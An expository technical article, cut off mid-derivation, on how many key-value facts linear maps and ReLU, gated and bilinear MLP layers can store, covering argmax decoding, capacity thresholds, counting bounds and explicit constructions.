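# How many facts a neural network layer can store: linear maps compared with ReLU, gated and bilinear MLPs

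## What it means for a layer to store a fact

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of d numbers and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between them transform each token's vector separately. When a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the pairing of France with Paris must come from its weights. Researchers who probed trained models found many such pairings in the MLPs, where they work like entries in a lookup table that takes in a vector for the subject and outputs a vector that points to the answer. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) start from that finding in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* and study how large a layer has to be to store a given number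 of facts.

Whether an MLP's nonlinear step lets it store more facts than a plain matrix with the same number of weights depends on what counts as storing a fact.

### Keys, values and the decoding rule

A fact pairs an input vector, called a key, with the output vector the layer should return for it, called a value. There are F keys and V possible values, all vectors of d numbers. A fact set assigns one of the V values to every key, and several keys may share a value, as several cities share a country.

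A layer's output hardly ever equals one of the values exactly, so some rule has to turn the output into an answer. The usual rule is argmax decoding: compute the inner product of the output with each of the V value vectors, call the result that value's score, and choose the value with the highest score. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, applied this rule to a memory made of a single matrix, and most later theory keeps it. In the definition that Dugan and colleagues use, a layer g stores a fact set if, for every key k with value v and every other value v′,

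⟨g(k), v⟩ > ⟨g(k), v′⟩.

A language model ends with the same comparison, since it turns scores into probabilities and the highest score gets the highest probability. The definition doesn't depend on the size of the gap, called the margin, but the margin matters a great deal when keys are noisy.

Suppose a layer stores three facts in two dimensions, with keys k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and k₃ = (0.8, −0.6) and values v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). The layer is a 2 × 2 matrix W. The oldest way to build W is the Hebbian rule, which adds up the outer products of each value with its key. The output for an input x is the sum of the three values, each weighted by the inner product of x with its key. For k₁ the weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so the output is v₁ + 0.8v₂ + 0.8v₃ = (0.52, 1.44). The inner products of this output with v₁, v₂ and v₃ are 0.52, 1.44 and 0.84, so the layer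 returns v₂ instead of v₁. The error occurs because k₂ and k₃ are similar to k₁, which adds large multiples of v₂ and v₃ to the output. This interference is called crosstalk, and Cabannes and colleagues illustrate a three-fact case that fails in the same way.

The trouble lies in the recipe, because another 2 × 2 matrix stores all three facts. Let W have the rows (5, 20) and (3, 28):

| Key | Output | Score of v₁ | Score of v₂ | Score of v₃ |
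|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | (5, 3) | **5** | 3 | −0.6 |
| k₂ | (16, 19.2) | 16 | **19.2** | 5.76 |
| k₃ | (−8, −14.4) | −8 | −14.4 | **−6.72** |

Every key now gets its own value, although the outputs are very different from the values. For k₃, even the highest score is negative.

Because one setting of four weights fails where another succeeds, a statement about a type of layer has to refer to its best possible weights. One measure is the smallest number of parameters P that a type of layer needs to store facts over given keys and values. Dugan and colleagues require that the layer type be able to store every possible fact set over those keys and values, with weights chosen afresh for each. Capacity is the largest number of facts F that a layer of given size can store. If the vectors are random, whether a layer can store the facts depends on the draw, and capacity becomes a threshold. *Factual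 recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) defines this threshold for a square matrix: as d grows, suitable weights almost surely exist below it and almost surely do not exist above it.

### Four kinds of layer

The layers compared here differ in what they compute between input and output. In the formulas below, A and G are matrices with m rows and d columns, B has d rows and m columns, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The m intermediate numbers are called hidden units, and m is the hidden width.

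| Layer | Output for input x | Parameters P |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Wx | d² |
| ReLU layer | B max(0, Ax) | 2md |
| Gated layer | B(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ax) | 3md |
| Bilinear layer | B(Gx ⊙ Ax) | 3md |

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, x), applied to each hidden unit. In a gated layer, σ is an activation function that can be a sigmoid, a ReLU or the smooth function Swish; the Swish version is called SwiGLU. A bilinear layer omits σ, so each hidden unit is a product of two linear functions of the input. The counts above ignore biases, which are constants added inside the formulas that contribute a few parameters per hidden unit.

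Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested gated and bilinear layers inside transformers. These layers have three weight matrices where a ReLU layer has two, so he cut their hidden width by a third to keep the number of parameters equal. With d = 768, a ReLU layer of width 3,072 and a gated layer of width 2,048 both have 4,718,592 parameters, eight times as many as a square linear map (589,824). At equal size, the gated and bilinear layers predicted missing text better. Log-perplexity, for which lower is better, was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with the bilinear layer and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Developers of large models adopted SwiGLU anyway, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use it. Perplexity on general text depends on grammar and style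 as well as knowledge, so this experiment cannot show which layer stores the most facts.

Without its ReLU, a ReLU layer outputs BAx, where BA is a d × d matrix. Increasing the width m up to d expands the set of matrices that BA can equal. Beyond m = d, the extra parameters in A and B don't expand it further, because BA can already equal any d × d matrix. Any benefit from width beyond d therefore depends on the nonlinearity.

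The toy keys also have a fact set that no linear map can store, in which k₂ and k₃ both map to v₁ and k₁ maps to v₂. Since k₁ = (k₂ + k₃)/1.6, the output for k₁ is the sum of the outputs for k₂ and k₃, divided by 1.6. If W decodes k₂ and k₃ correctly, both of their outputs score v₁ above v₂, so the output for k₁ does too and cannot decode to v₂. A ReLU layer can store this fact set with three hidden units, where unit i computes max(0, ⟨kᵢ, x⟩ − 0.9). Each key has inner product 1 with itself and at most 0.8 with the others, so kᵢ activates only unit i, with value 0.1. If column i of B is ten times the value that belongs to kᵢ, the output for kᵢ is exactly that value. With twelve weights and three biases, this layer can store any of the 27 possible fact sets over these keys and values, while a linear map with its four weights cannot.

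A linear map may store far fewer facts when keys share values. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that a linear map can store about d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, assuming no two keys share a value. They note that without this assumption, the capacity may be as low as d.

### Decoding against exact reproduction

The three-unit layer above reproduces each value exactly, but it needs one hidden unit per fact. Dugan and colleagues describe the same construction for any number of keys. It has m = F hidden units and about 2dF parameters, or about 2,000 parameters per fact at d = 1,000.

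Reproducing an output vector of d numbers imposes d equations on a layer's weights, so reproducing F facts imposes dF equations. If the target vectors are arbitrary, any layer needs about dF adjustable weights. A linear map has d² weights, so it can reproduce arbitrary targets for at most d keys.

Decoding replaces those equations with V − 1 inequalities per fact. The weights of a matrix W can be treated as one point in a space of d² dimensions. Each independent equation reduces the dimension of the set of allowed points by one, so d² of them determine W completely. An inequality only rules out the points on one side of a boundary, so many more than d² inequalities can hold at the same time. This is how a matrix can store far more than d facts. Nichani and colleagues attribute the rise in capacity from order d to order d² to this change of goal, because the classical memory models of the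 1970s and 1980s had to match a stored pattern exactly, whereas a language model only has to pick the right item from a fixed list.

A layer can store still more facts under a weaker criterion. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exact limit for a d × d linear map under argmax decoding of random vectors is d² = 2F log F. The logarithm arises because the right value must outscore the strongest wrong value, which scores much higher than a typical one. If F grows in proportion to d², no matrix gets every answer right, but the right value can still outrank all but a set fraction of its competitors. That may be good enough where later layers refine the result. A claimed capacity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these criteria it refers to.

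To store more than d facts, a layer needs both argmax decoding and keys that are not all orthogonal. The inner product of any two orthogonal keys is zero, so they cause no crosstalk and the Hebbian rule works perfectly. But a d-dimensional space contains at most d nonzero, mutually orthogonal vectors, so a layer with orthogonal keys can store at most d facts.

A d-dimensional space can hold far more nearly orthogonal vectors than exactly orthogonal ones. Two random directions typically have an inner product of size about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000, and the probability that its size exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). A million random keys form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so with d = 1,000, the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than 0.25 is at most about 0.03. The probability that there is no such pair is therefore above 97%. For any fixed limit on overlap, the number of vectors that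 fit grows exponentially with d. But nearly orthogonal keys still overlap slightly, and with enough facts these overlaps add up to crosstalk that the layer has to overcome.

For this reason, most of the theory draws keys and values at random, from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution, and treats them as fixed. Nichani and colleagues justify this by arguing that the layer is part of a larger network, which uses the same vectors for many purposes and will not adjust them for one memory. Because the vectors are random, the labelling of the facts doesn't matter, so an experiment can pair key i with value i and still test an arbitrary pairing. Giorlandino and colleagues add that, for a linear map, stretching the random vectors along some directions makes no difference as long as they still span all d dimensions, because W can absorb the stretching.

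### The counting limit

However clever its construction, a layer can store no more than its weights can distinguish. Suppose the layer has P parameters of b bits each. Then it has at most 2^(bP) different settings. The keys and values are fixed in advance, so each setting produces one definite output for every key, and decoding turns each output into one definite value. One setting therefore stores at most one fact set. There are V possible values for the first key, V for the second, and so on, which makes V^F fact sets. If the layer type is to store any of them on demand, it needs at least as many settings as there are fact sets:

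2^(bP) ≥ V^F, or bP ≥ F log₂ V.

Dugan and colleagues prove that P must be at least of order F log V when the number of bits per parameter is constant. With two possible values, the bound is one bit per fact.

Storing a million facts, each with a million possible values, takes log₂ V = 19.93 bits per fact, or about 20 million bits (2.5 megabytes) in total. With 16-bit weights, that requires at least 1.25 million parameters, so a layer can store at most 0.8 facts per parameter. At that precision, the ReLU layer in Shazeer's experiment, with 4.7 million parameters, could hold at most 3.8 million such facts. If no two keys may share a value, the number of possible fact sets drops to a million factorial, which reduces the requirement only to 18.5 million bits.

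The bound is in bits, and the number of parameters it implies depends on their precision. Some networks memorise more labels than they have parameters, but each parameter must then hold a very large number of bits. The 20 million bits cover only the information about which key goes with which value, not the key and value vectors themselves. At d = 1,000, two lists of a million vectors contain two billion numbers, far more than the layer does.

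The limit applies to typical fact sets, not just a few difficult ones. Nichani and colleagues show this by drawing the fact set at random and bounding the average loss of a model written in B bits. For equally likely keys, a model with half the required bits has an average loss of at least about half that of uniform guessing over all V values. A fact set with a pattern can need fewer bits. If every value equals its key, for instance, the identity matrix stores the whole set and there is nothing to memorise.

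The proof does not depend on what the layer computes between input and output, so the 20-million-bit requirement applies equally to linear, ReLU, gated and bilinear layers. A nonlinearity cannot lower this requirement, but it can help a layer come closer to it by wasting fewer bits. A layer wastes bits when different weights give the same answers, as when doubling every entry of W changes no answer.

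Linear and bilinear layers also can't store certain fact sets, whatever their size. Without biases, as in the table, a linear map sends a key k and its opposite −k to opposite outputs. This reverses the order of all the scores, so the map can never give both keys the same value. In a bilinear layer the two sign changes cancel, so both keys get the same output and therefore the same value. ReLU and gated layers can give the two keys either the same value or different ones.

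## Storing facts in a linear map, and where it stops

To tell whether a nonlinearity adds capacity, we need to know how much a plain matrix can store without one. For random keys and values, that capacity is now known exactly. The Hebbian rule is the easiest way to see where the result comes from, because we can estimate its errors by hand.

### Signal against crosstalk

The Hebbian matrix, W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, failed on the three-fact example because the keys were similar. For random keys, which are nearly orthogonal, it works until the crosstalk grows too large. Suppose every key has a value of its own, so that V = F, and all the vectors are random with length close to 1. The score of value vⱼ for key kᵢ is then

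⟨vⱼ, Wkᵢ⟩ = Σₗ ⟨vⱼ, vₗ⟩⟨kₗ, kᵢ⟩.

For the right value (j = i), the term with l = i is close to 1. Every other term is the product of two inner products of size about 1/√d, so it has size about 1/d and a random sign. These terms mostly cancel, and the sum of F of them is crosstalk with a standard deviation of σ = √F/d. The score of a wrong value is almost entirely crosstalk, with the same standard deviation. With d = 1,000 and F = 10,000 facts, σ is 0.1, so the right scores scatter around 1 and the wrong scores around 0.

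A gap of ten standard deviations looks safe, but each right score has to beat 9,999 wrong ones, and this has to happen for all 10,000 keys. The largest of F Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log F), where log is the natural logarithm. Since σ = √F/d, this equals √(2α), with

α = F log F / d².

Giorlandino and colleagues call α the load. By the same estimate, the lowest of the F right scores is about 1 − √(2α). At 10,000 facts the load is 0.092, so a typical key's best wrong score is about 0.43, the lowest right score is about 0.57, and the rule still stores everything. The two scores meet at 0.5 when α = 1/8, which is about 13,200 facts for d = 1,000.

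Nichani and colleagues proved a looser version, in which the rule works if d² exceeds F(log F)⁴ by a large enough constant factor. Barnfield and colleagues lowered the requirement to d² > 8F log F, or equivalently α < 1/8, and state that the constant 8 cannot be lowered for this rule. The rule remains attractive because it needs no training, and adding a fact means adding one outer product. Nichani and colleagues point out that a single step of gradient descent produces the same matrix if the loss rewards high scores for right answers and ignores the scores of wrong ones. They also prove that the rule still works when each weight is rounded to a number of bits proportional to log d.

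### The best possible matrix

The estimate also shows where the Hebbian rule wastes capacity. A typical right score is 1, not 1 − √(2α), and the best wrong score doesn't reach 1 until α = 1/2. Between α = 1/8 and α = 1/2, the rule therefore gets most keys right and fails on those whose right score is low by chance. A better matrix would raise those low scores and leave most keys alone.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that every load below 1/2 is achievable. They split the d coordinates into a large block and a small reserve, and build a Hebbian matrix on the large block. They show that at most a fraction 1/√(log F) of all keys then have a margin below a fixed tolerance. For each of these keys, they add one more outer product that uses only the reserve coordinates and is scaled to the key's deficit. Because these keys are few, the added products cause little crosstalk among themselves, and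 every margin ends up positive.

The other half of the proof has to rule out every matrix at once. Storing the facts means that ⟨W, (vᵢ − vⱼ)kᵢᵀ⟩ is positive for every key i and every wrong value j, where the inner product of two matrices multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose some weighted sum of the matrices (vᵢ − vⱼ)kᵢᵀ, with weights that are nonnegative and not all zero, equals the zero matrix. Its inner product with W would then have to be zero and positive at the same time, so no W can exist. The impossible fact set from the toy example, where k₂ and k₃ map to v₁ and k₁ maps to v₂, has such a certificate:

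(v₁ − v₂)k₂ᵀ + (v₁ − v₂)k₃ᵀ + 1.6(v₂ − v₁)k₁ᵀ = 0,

because k₂ + k₃ = 1.6k₁. Barnfield and colleagues show that for random vectors at any load above 1/2, a certificate of this kind exists with probability approaching 1 as the sizes grow. They first choose positive weights that make the sum nearly zero. Then they show that small changes to those weights can cancel whatever is left without making any of them negative.

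With d = 1,000, a load of 1/2 corresponds to about 46,500 facts in a million weights, or one fact per 21 or 22 weights. That is 3.5 times the Hebbian figure. Picking one value out of 46,500 takes 15.5 bits, so the matrix holds about 721,000 bits, or 0.72 bits per weight. The number of bits per weight at the threshold is the same for every d, since F log₂ F / d² is 1/(2 log 2) there. This calculation assumes that keys can share values. For the one-to-one fact sets that the theorem covers, the matrix holds 0.65 bits per weight at d = 1,000. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, the facts account for less than 5% of the storage.

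### Private lists of wrong answers

Giorlandino and colleagues reached the same threshold from a simplified problem, and their derivation also explains what the best weights do. The original problem is hard because all keys share one list of values, so the inequalities for different keys depend on each other. In their decoupled model, each key has its own list of F random values, one of which is the right one. A fixed matrix then gets each key right with probability 1/F, independently of the others, so it gets all F keys right with probability (1/F)^F = e^(−F log F). Since the matrix has d² adjustable numbers, solutions run out when F log F reaches some fixed multiple of d², which remains to be calculated.

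They found it with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for computing the typical volume of a set of solutions. At low load, two randomly chosen matrices that store all the facts can point in quite different directions. As the load rises, the solutions crowd together, and at α = 1/2 the volume shrinks to zero. The replica method isn't rigorous, so they also proved the threshold for the decoupled model. That proof doesn't cover the shared list, but Barnfield and colleagues, who had conjectured 1/2 in the first version of their paper, proved it for the shared list in a revision. Both problems therefore have the same capacity for an unrestricted square matrix.

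The decoupled analysis also shows how the optimal weights outperform the Hebbian ones. When W is rescaled so that the wrong scores have standard deviation 1, the wrong scores look like Gaussian noise in both matrices, but the right scores differ. The Hebbian right scores also have standard deviation 1, around a mean of d/√F. At 46,500 facts and d = 1,000, that mean is 4.64, while a typical key's highest wrong score is about 4.2, so by the Gaussian estimate roughly a third of the keys decode wrongly. The optimal matrix's right scores are packed closely together, just above the level that the highest wrong scores reach. Giorlandino and colleagues saw this in trained maps with d = 150, where, below the threshold, the right scores varied far less than the wrong ones.

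The optimal matrix stores more facts than the Hebbian matrix, but with smaller margins. A Hebbian matrix well below its limit scores the right value well above the others for most keys, whereas an optimal matrix near α = 1/2 scores every right value only slightly above the others. Keys inside a transformer reach the layer with some noise, so the usable capacity there is lower than 46,500.

### Why real sizes do better than the limit

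Trained linear maps of ordinary size store more facts than the capacity formula allows. The formula's threshold holds in the limit of infinite d, and the largest of F Gaussian numbers approaches √(2 log F) very slowly. For F = 46,500, √(2 log F) is 4.64, but the typical largest value is about 4.2. The largest competing score is therefore lower than it would be in the limit, so more facts fit.

Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a corrected threshold,

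d² = F(2 log F − 3 log log F),

up to smaller terms. It comes from a simpler model in which all the score directions are independent, and nobody has proved it for the real problem. To test it, they trained maps with a very weak penalty on large weights. As the best available margin shrinks, a map needs larger weights to reach a given loss, so a peak in the size of the weights marks the threshold. Across seven dimensions the location of the peak moved with a fitted slope of −2.97, where the conjecture predicts −3. If the smaller terms are ignored, the formula puts the limit for d = 1,000 at about 66,700 facts, a load of 0.74. Even at a trillion facts the load would still be 0.61.

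Giorlandino and colleagues measured the threshold by searching for the largest number of facts that a trained map retrieves without error, at dimensions d from 24 to 512. The critical load fell as d grew. A straight-line fit to the larger sizes, plotted against 1/log d, extrapolates to 0.50 ± 0.01 at infinite d, which agrees with the theory.

These experiments work because fitting an unrestricted linear map is a convex problem, with no bad local minima. Barnfield and colleagues note that if some matrix stores all the facts, minimising cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicting one item from a list) with a vanishing penalty on the weights will find one. Their own repair construction isn't a practical alternative, because its "small" reserve has d/(log F)^(1/8) coordinates, which would be 743 of the 1,000 for 46,500 facts and d = 1,000.

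### Two matrices in place of one

A ReLU layer without its ReLU is the factored linear map BA. If m is smaller than d, this map has rank at most m, so its outputs span at most m dimensions. Nichani and colleagues extended the Hebbian rule to the factored map by first passing the keys through m random directions. They showed that the resulting map stores F facts when md exceeds F by a factor of a power of log F, so storage still grows nearly in proportion to the number of weights.

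Giorlandino and colleagues found the exact constants. Every matrix stretches space by d factors along d perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. Their formula says that a map of rank m reaches the full threshold of 1/2 multiplied by a share, namely the part of the total squared singular values of a random square matrix that belongs to its m largest ones. The largest quarter of the singular values holds 62% of the total, and the largest half holds 89%. The threshold is therefore about 0.31 at m = d/4, 0.45 at m = d/2 and 0.50 at m = d. (The caption of their figure prints 0.46 for the middle case, but the formula evaluates to 0.447.)

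The factored map stores 2md weights, but not all of them do separate work. Multiplying B by any invertible m × m matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged, so for m ≤ d only 2md − m² degrees of freedom remain. The limiting thresholds give these numbers for d = 1,000:

| Layer | Stored weights | Degrees of freedom | Facts | Facts per 1,000 stored weights | Facts per 1,000 degrees of freedom |
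|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored, m = 250 | 500,000 | 437,500 | 30,200 | 60 | 69 |
| Factored, m = 500 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 42,000 | 42 | 56 |
| Factored, m = 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 46,500 | 23 | 47 |
| Factored, m = 4,000 | 8,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 46,500 | 6 | 47 |
| Single square matrix | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 46,500 | 47 | 47 |

The narrow map stores the most facts per weight. With half the weights of a square matrix, it stores 65% as many facts, because the directions it drops contribute least. As m becomes a small fraction of d, the formula approaches F log F = 2md, which is twice the yield per weight of a square matrix, but the total number of facts is then small.

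A factored linear map wastes weights when its hidden width m is greater than d. Transformers commonly use a hidden width of 4d, and at d = 1,000 a linear layer of that shape uses eight million weights to store what one million could. If such a layer is the baseline for an MLP of equal size, the MLP will look better per parameter than it should, because the baseline's extra weights add no capacity.

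The evidence for ranks below d is a little weaker than for the square matrix. The formula is proved exactly for the decoupled model. With a shared list of values, Giorlandino and colleagues prove that loads below the formula are achievable, but not that higher loads are impossible. Their experiments suggest that higher loads are impossible, since at m = d/4 and m = d/2, maps trained on the decoupled and shared-list problems started to fail at indistinguishable loads. They developed the proof with substantial help from the language model Claude Opus 5.5, which produced the first version, and report having checked all of it themselves.

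### The ceiling at d²

The table shows the first limit of linear maps. Once m reaches d, the capacity stays at about d²/(2 log F) unless d increases. Splitting the facts among several linear maps and adding their outputs doesn't help, because a sum of matrices is a single matrix.

By the limiting formula, the layer in Shazeer's experiment, with d = 768 and 4.7 million weights, could store about 28,700 facts without its ReLU. For a million facts, F log F is 13.8 million, so a linear map needs d² = 27.6 million, or d of about 5,260. The conjectured correction for finite sizes lowers d to about 4,440. Either way, the map needs far more parameters than the counting limit for a million facts, which is 1.25 million 16-bit parameters.

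In practice, enlarging the linear map takes more than the 27.6 million weights counted here, because d is the width of the whole network. Every attention layer, every MLP and the table of token vectors grow with it. A ReLU layer can store more facts without widening the rest of the network, because its hidden units compute new features of the key, and the number of these features grows with m.

### Few values shared by many keys

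The threshold of 1/2 applies when each key has its own value. In real fact sets, many keys often share a value. Thousands of cities map to about 200 countries, and a yes-or-no property maps every key to one of two values. A linear map can do much worse on such sets, even though each fact carries less information.

The score of value vⱼ for key x is ⟨vⱼ, Wx⟩ = ⟨Wᵀvⱼ, x⟩, so W affects the answers only through the V vectors Wᵀvⱼ, which contain Vd numbers. Decoding depends only on differences between scores, so only (V − 1)d numbers matter. With 200 countries as the values and d = 1,000, that is 199,000 numbers, compared with the million weights in W. A factored map of width V − 1 can reproduce every answer that the full matrix gives, so in this example extra hidden width stops helping at m = 199, well before m = d.

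With two values the whole matrix reduces to a single vector w = Wᵀ(v₁ − v₂), and a key decodes to v₁ if ⟨w, x⟩ is positive and to v₂ if it is negative. The question of how many facts fit is then an old one, which Thomas Cover settled in 1965. Each key cuts the space of possible vectors w in two, along the plane where ⟨w, k⟩ = 0. All the w in one of the resulting regions give the same answers, so the number of regions is the number of fact sets that the map can store. For F keys in general position it is

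2 Σᵢ₌₀^(d−1) C(F − 1, i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. In two dimensions, F lines through the origin cut the plane into 2F sectors. The three toy keys give six sectors, but there are eight ways to assign two values to three keys. The two that are missing are those in which k₂ and k₃ share a value and k₁ has the other one.

By the formula, a map can store exactly half of all 2^F possible yes-or-no fact sets when F = 2d. For d = 1,000, the fraction drops sharply around that point, from about 99% at 1,900 keys to half at 2,000 and about 1.5% at 2,100. So a million weights hold roughly 2,000 facts.

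The Hebbian rule does even worse. If another key has the same value as the queried key, it adds about 1/√d to the crosstalk instead of 1/d, because the keys are nearly orthogonal but the values are identical. With two values, all the other keys add this larger amount. The estimate used above then gives F log F = d/2, or about 107 facts at d = 1,000. This is why Nichani and colleagues had to assume that no two keys share a value.

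When the number of values V is between two and one per key, the argument from the decoupled model gives a rough estimate of capacity. Each fact takes on the order of log V weights instead of log F, and (V − 1)d weights are available, so for V below d the capacity should be of order Vd/log V. For the 200 countries this is about 38,000 facts, up to a constant factor that none of these proofs determines.

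### Telling the limits apart

A linear map with d = 1,000 fails on 10,000 yes-or-no facts because 10,000 is five times 2d. The d² ceiling isn't the cause, since the load F log F / d² is 0.09, far below 1/2. If each of the same 10,000 keys had its own value, the facts would carry about 13 times as much information, yet even the Hebbian matrix would store them. Relabelling the keys this way is therefore a quick test. If the map can then store the set, it failed before because the facts had too few distinct values.

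A second test is to double d from 1,000 to 2,000. When each key has its own value, this raises the limiting capacity from 46,500 facts to about 166,000, or about 3.6 times as many. With two values, the limit only rises from 2,000 to 4,000. In either case, if accuracy improves when m rises past d, the improvement comes from the training procedure, not from added capacity.

The errors also differ. When a map is given more facts than the d² ceiling allows, the right value still ranks near the top. For the Hebbian matrix, Barnfield and colleagues estimate that the right value typically scores higher than a fraction Φ(d/√F) of its competitors, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With 100,000 facts at d = 1,000, more than any linear map could store, about 80 of the 100,000 values score higher than the right one, so a shortlist of a few hundred candidates would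 still contain the right value for most facts. With only two possible values, a shortlist can't help, and the best accuracy a linear map can reach falls towards 50% as F grows far beyond 2d.

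## Storing facts in a ReLU layer

Increasing the hidden width m beyond d doesn't increase the capacity of a linear map, but a ReLU layer's capacity can keep growing with m. The known constructions differ widely in the number of parameters they use per fact. The simplest uses 2d, and the ones that use fewer have other drawbacks.

### One hidden unit per fact

The three-unit layer for the toy keys gave each key its own hidden unit. The same construction works for random keys, as long as each unit subtracts a threshold higher than the overlap between any two keys. For a million random keys at d = 1,000, a threshold of 0.25 is almost always high enough, and each unit then outputs 0.75 for its own key and 0 for every other key.

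This layer tolerates noise. If an input is close enough to kᵢ to activate only unit i, the output is a positive multiple of the right value, so it decodes to the same answer.

At 16 bits per parameter, however, storing a million facts this way at d = 1,000 takes 1,600 times as many bits as the counting limit of 20 million. The extra bits are wasted because A is a copy of the list of keys and B is a copy of the list of values, and the rest of the network already has both lists.

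Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* that F hidden units are enough to store values for any F distinct keys, with any activation that is not a polynomial. Each possible hidden unit produces a list of F numbers, one for each key. If the activation is not a polynomial, these lists span the F-dimensional space, so some F units have linearly independent lists. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the output weights, and the same F units serve all d output numbers. The argument fails for polynomial activations because a polynomial of fixed degree has a fixed number of coefficients, however wide the layer is.

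### Serving d keys with a few units

In 1988 Eric Baum found a much smaller network for storing yes-or-no facts. It uses threshold units, which output 1 if a linear function of the input is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The keys have to be in general position, meaning no hyperplane contains more than d of them. Random keys meet this condition with probability 1.

Any d keys lie on a common hyperplane, the set of points x where ⟨u, x⟩ = b for some direction u and number b. Baum's method picks d keys whose answer is yes and finds their hyperplane. No other key lies on it, so a thin enough slab around the hyperplane contains these d keys and no others. Two threshold units detect the slab. One switches on at the near face and the other at the far face, so their difference is 1 inside the slab and 0 outside it. If at most half of the answers are yes, F/(2d) slabs cover all the yes keys, and the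 network needs about F/d units. If most answers are yes, the slabs can cover the no keys instead, which takes one more unit.

The toy keys show how this works in two dimensions. No linear map can send k₂ and k₃ to v₁ and k₁ to v₂. But k₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and k₃ = (0.8, −0.6) have the same first coordinate, and k₁ = (1, 0) has a larger one. Subtracting a unit that switches on at 0.9 from one that switches on at 0.7 gives 1 for k₂ and k₃ and 0 for k₁, which separates the two answers.

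Bubeck and colleagues extended the method to ReLU units and real-valued answers. They use two ReLU units with the same bias −b and nearly equal input weights, u + δw and u. If δ is small enough, the difference between their outputs, divided by δ, is ⟨w, x⟩ for every key with ⟨u, x⟩ > b and 0 for every key with ⟨u, x⟩ < b. Subtracting a second such pair, which switches on at the other face of the slab, leaves ⟨w, x⟩ inside the slab and 0 outside. The vector w has d entries, and the d keys in the slab impose d equations on it, so each key can have any answer. Each slab uses four units, so the layer has 4⌈F/d⌉ hidden units.

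For yes-or-no facts, one such number is enough. It is 1 for v₁ and −1 for v₂, and B multiplies it by v₁ − v₂. At d = 1,000, storing a million facts takes 1,000 slabs and 4,000 hidden units, or 8 parameters per fact. This is the usual m = 4d shape of a transformer's MLP. A linear map with the same d stores about 2,000 yes-or-no facts, however many weights it has.

### The price of thin slabs

The weights in this construction must be very precise. Along the direction u, random keys of length 1 spread over a range of about 1/√d, or 0.03 at d = 1,000. With F = 1,000,000 keys, the nearest key outside the group is typically about 1/(F√d), or 3 × 10⁻⁸, from the hyperplane. Noise of that size can push a key out of its slab, and 16-bit numbers, which carry about three significant digits, cannot specify the hyperplane accurately enough.

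Bubeck and colleagues calculate a network's total weight by multiplying the length of each hidden unit's input weight vector, including the bias, by the size of its output weight, and adding up the products. For random keys with yes-or-no answers, the total weight of the slab network is at least of order F²/√d, about 3 × 10¹⁰ in the example. The smallest total weight that can fit such data is of order √F, or about 1,000.

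The same paper also gives a construction that comes within logarithmic factors of this minimum. The slab network needs large weights because it divides by a small δ. This construction instead perturbs the weights with complex numbers so that the unwanted terms cancel on average, which means the perturbation doesn't have to be small. It needs about F/(dε) units, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the average squared error down to ε, with each key's error capped at 1. For answers of 1 and −1, a wrong sign means a squared error of at least 1, so at most a fraction ε of the yes-or-no facts come out wrong.

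### Why d output numbers bring the cost back to dF

The layer needs eight parameters per fact when it has to produce one number per key. A fact with many possible values needs an output vector of d numbers, and each output number needs its own vector w in every slab. All the output numbers can share the units with input weights u, but each needs its own units with input weights u + δw. A slab therefore needs 2d + 2 units instead of 4, and the whole layer needs about 2F units and 4dF parameters. This is twice as many units and parameters as a layer with one hidden unit per fact.

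Exactly reproducing F arbitrary vectors takes about dF weights in any layer, so sharing units more efficiently cannot remove the factor d. A layer can use fewer weights only if the facts are decoded by argmax, as with the Hebbian matrix.

### The Hebbian rule on random hidden units

Nichani and colleagues apply the Hebbian rule to the hidden units of the layer instead of to the key itself. In the simplest version, the rows aᵢ of A are random Gaussian vectors that have nothing to do with the facts. All the facts go into B, whose column i is

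bᵢ = (1/m) Σₗ vₗ hₖ(⟨aᵢ, kₗ⟩),

where vₗ is the value that belongs to key kₗ, and hₖ is the Hermite polynomial of degree k. The output for a key x is then the sum of all the values, each weighted by

K(kₗ, x) = (1/m) Σᵢ hₖ(⟨aᵢ, kₗ⟩) σ(⟨aᵢ, x⟩),

where σ is the activation function. K is the kernel of this memory: it scores how similar the two keys look to the hidden units. A good kernel is large when x = kₗ and close to zero for every other pair of keys.

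The Hermite polynomials make this kernel easy to compute. The first few are h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 and h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6. If s and t are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ, the average of hⱼ(s)hₖ(t) is ρᵏ when j = k and 0 otherwise. For j = k = 2, the average of s²t² is 1 + 2ρ², so the average of (s² − 1)(t² − 1) is 2ρ², and dividing by 2 gives ρ².

For keys of length 1, ⟨aᵢ, kₗ⟩ and ⟨aᵢ, x⟩ are standard Gaussian numbers whose correlation is ⟨kₗ, x⟩. Almost any activation function is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, σ = Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ. When K averages over many random rows aᵢ, every term with j ≠ k disappears, and what remains is

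K(kₗ, x) ≈ cₖ⟨kₗ, x⟩ᵏ.

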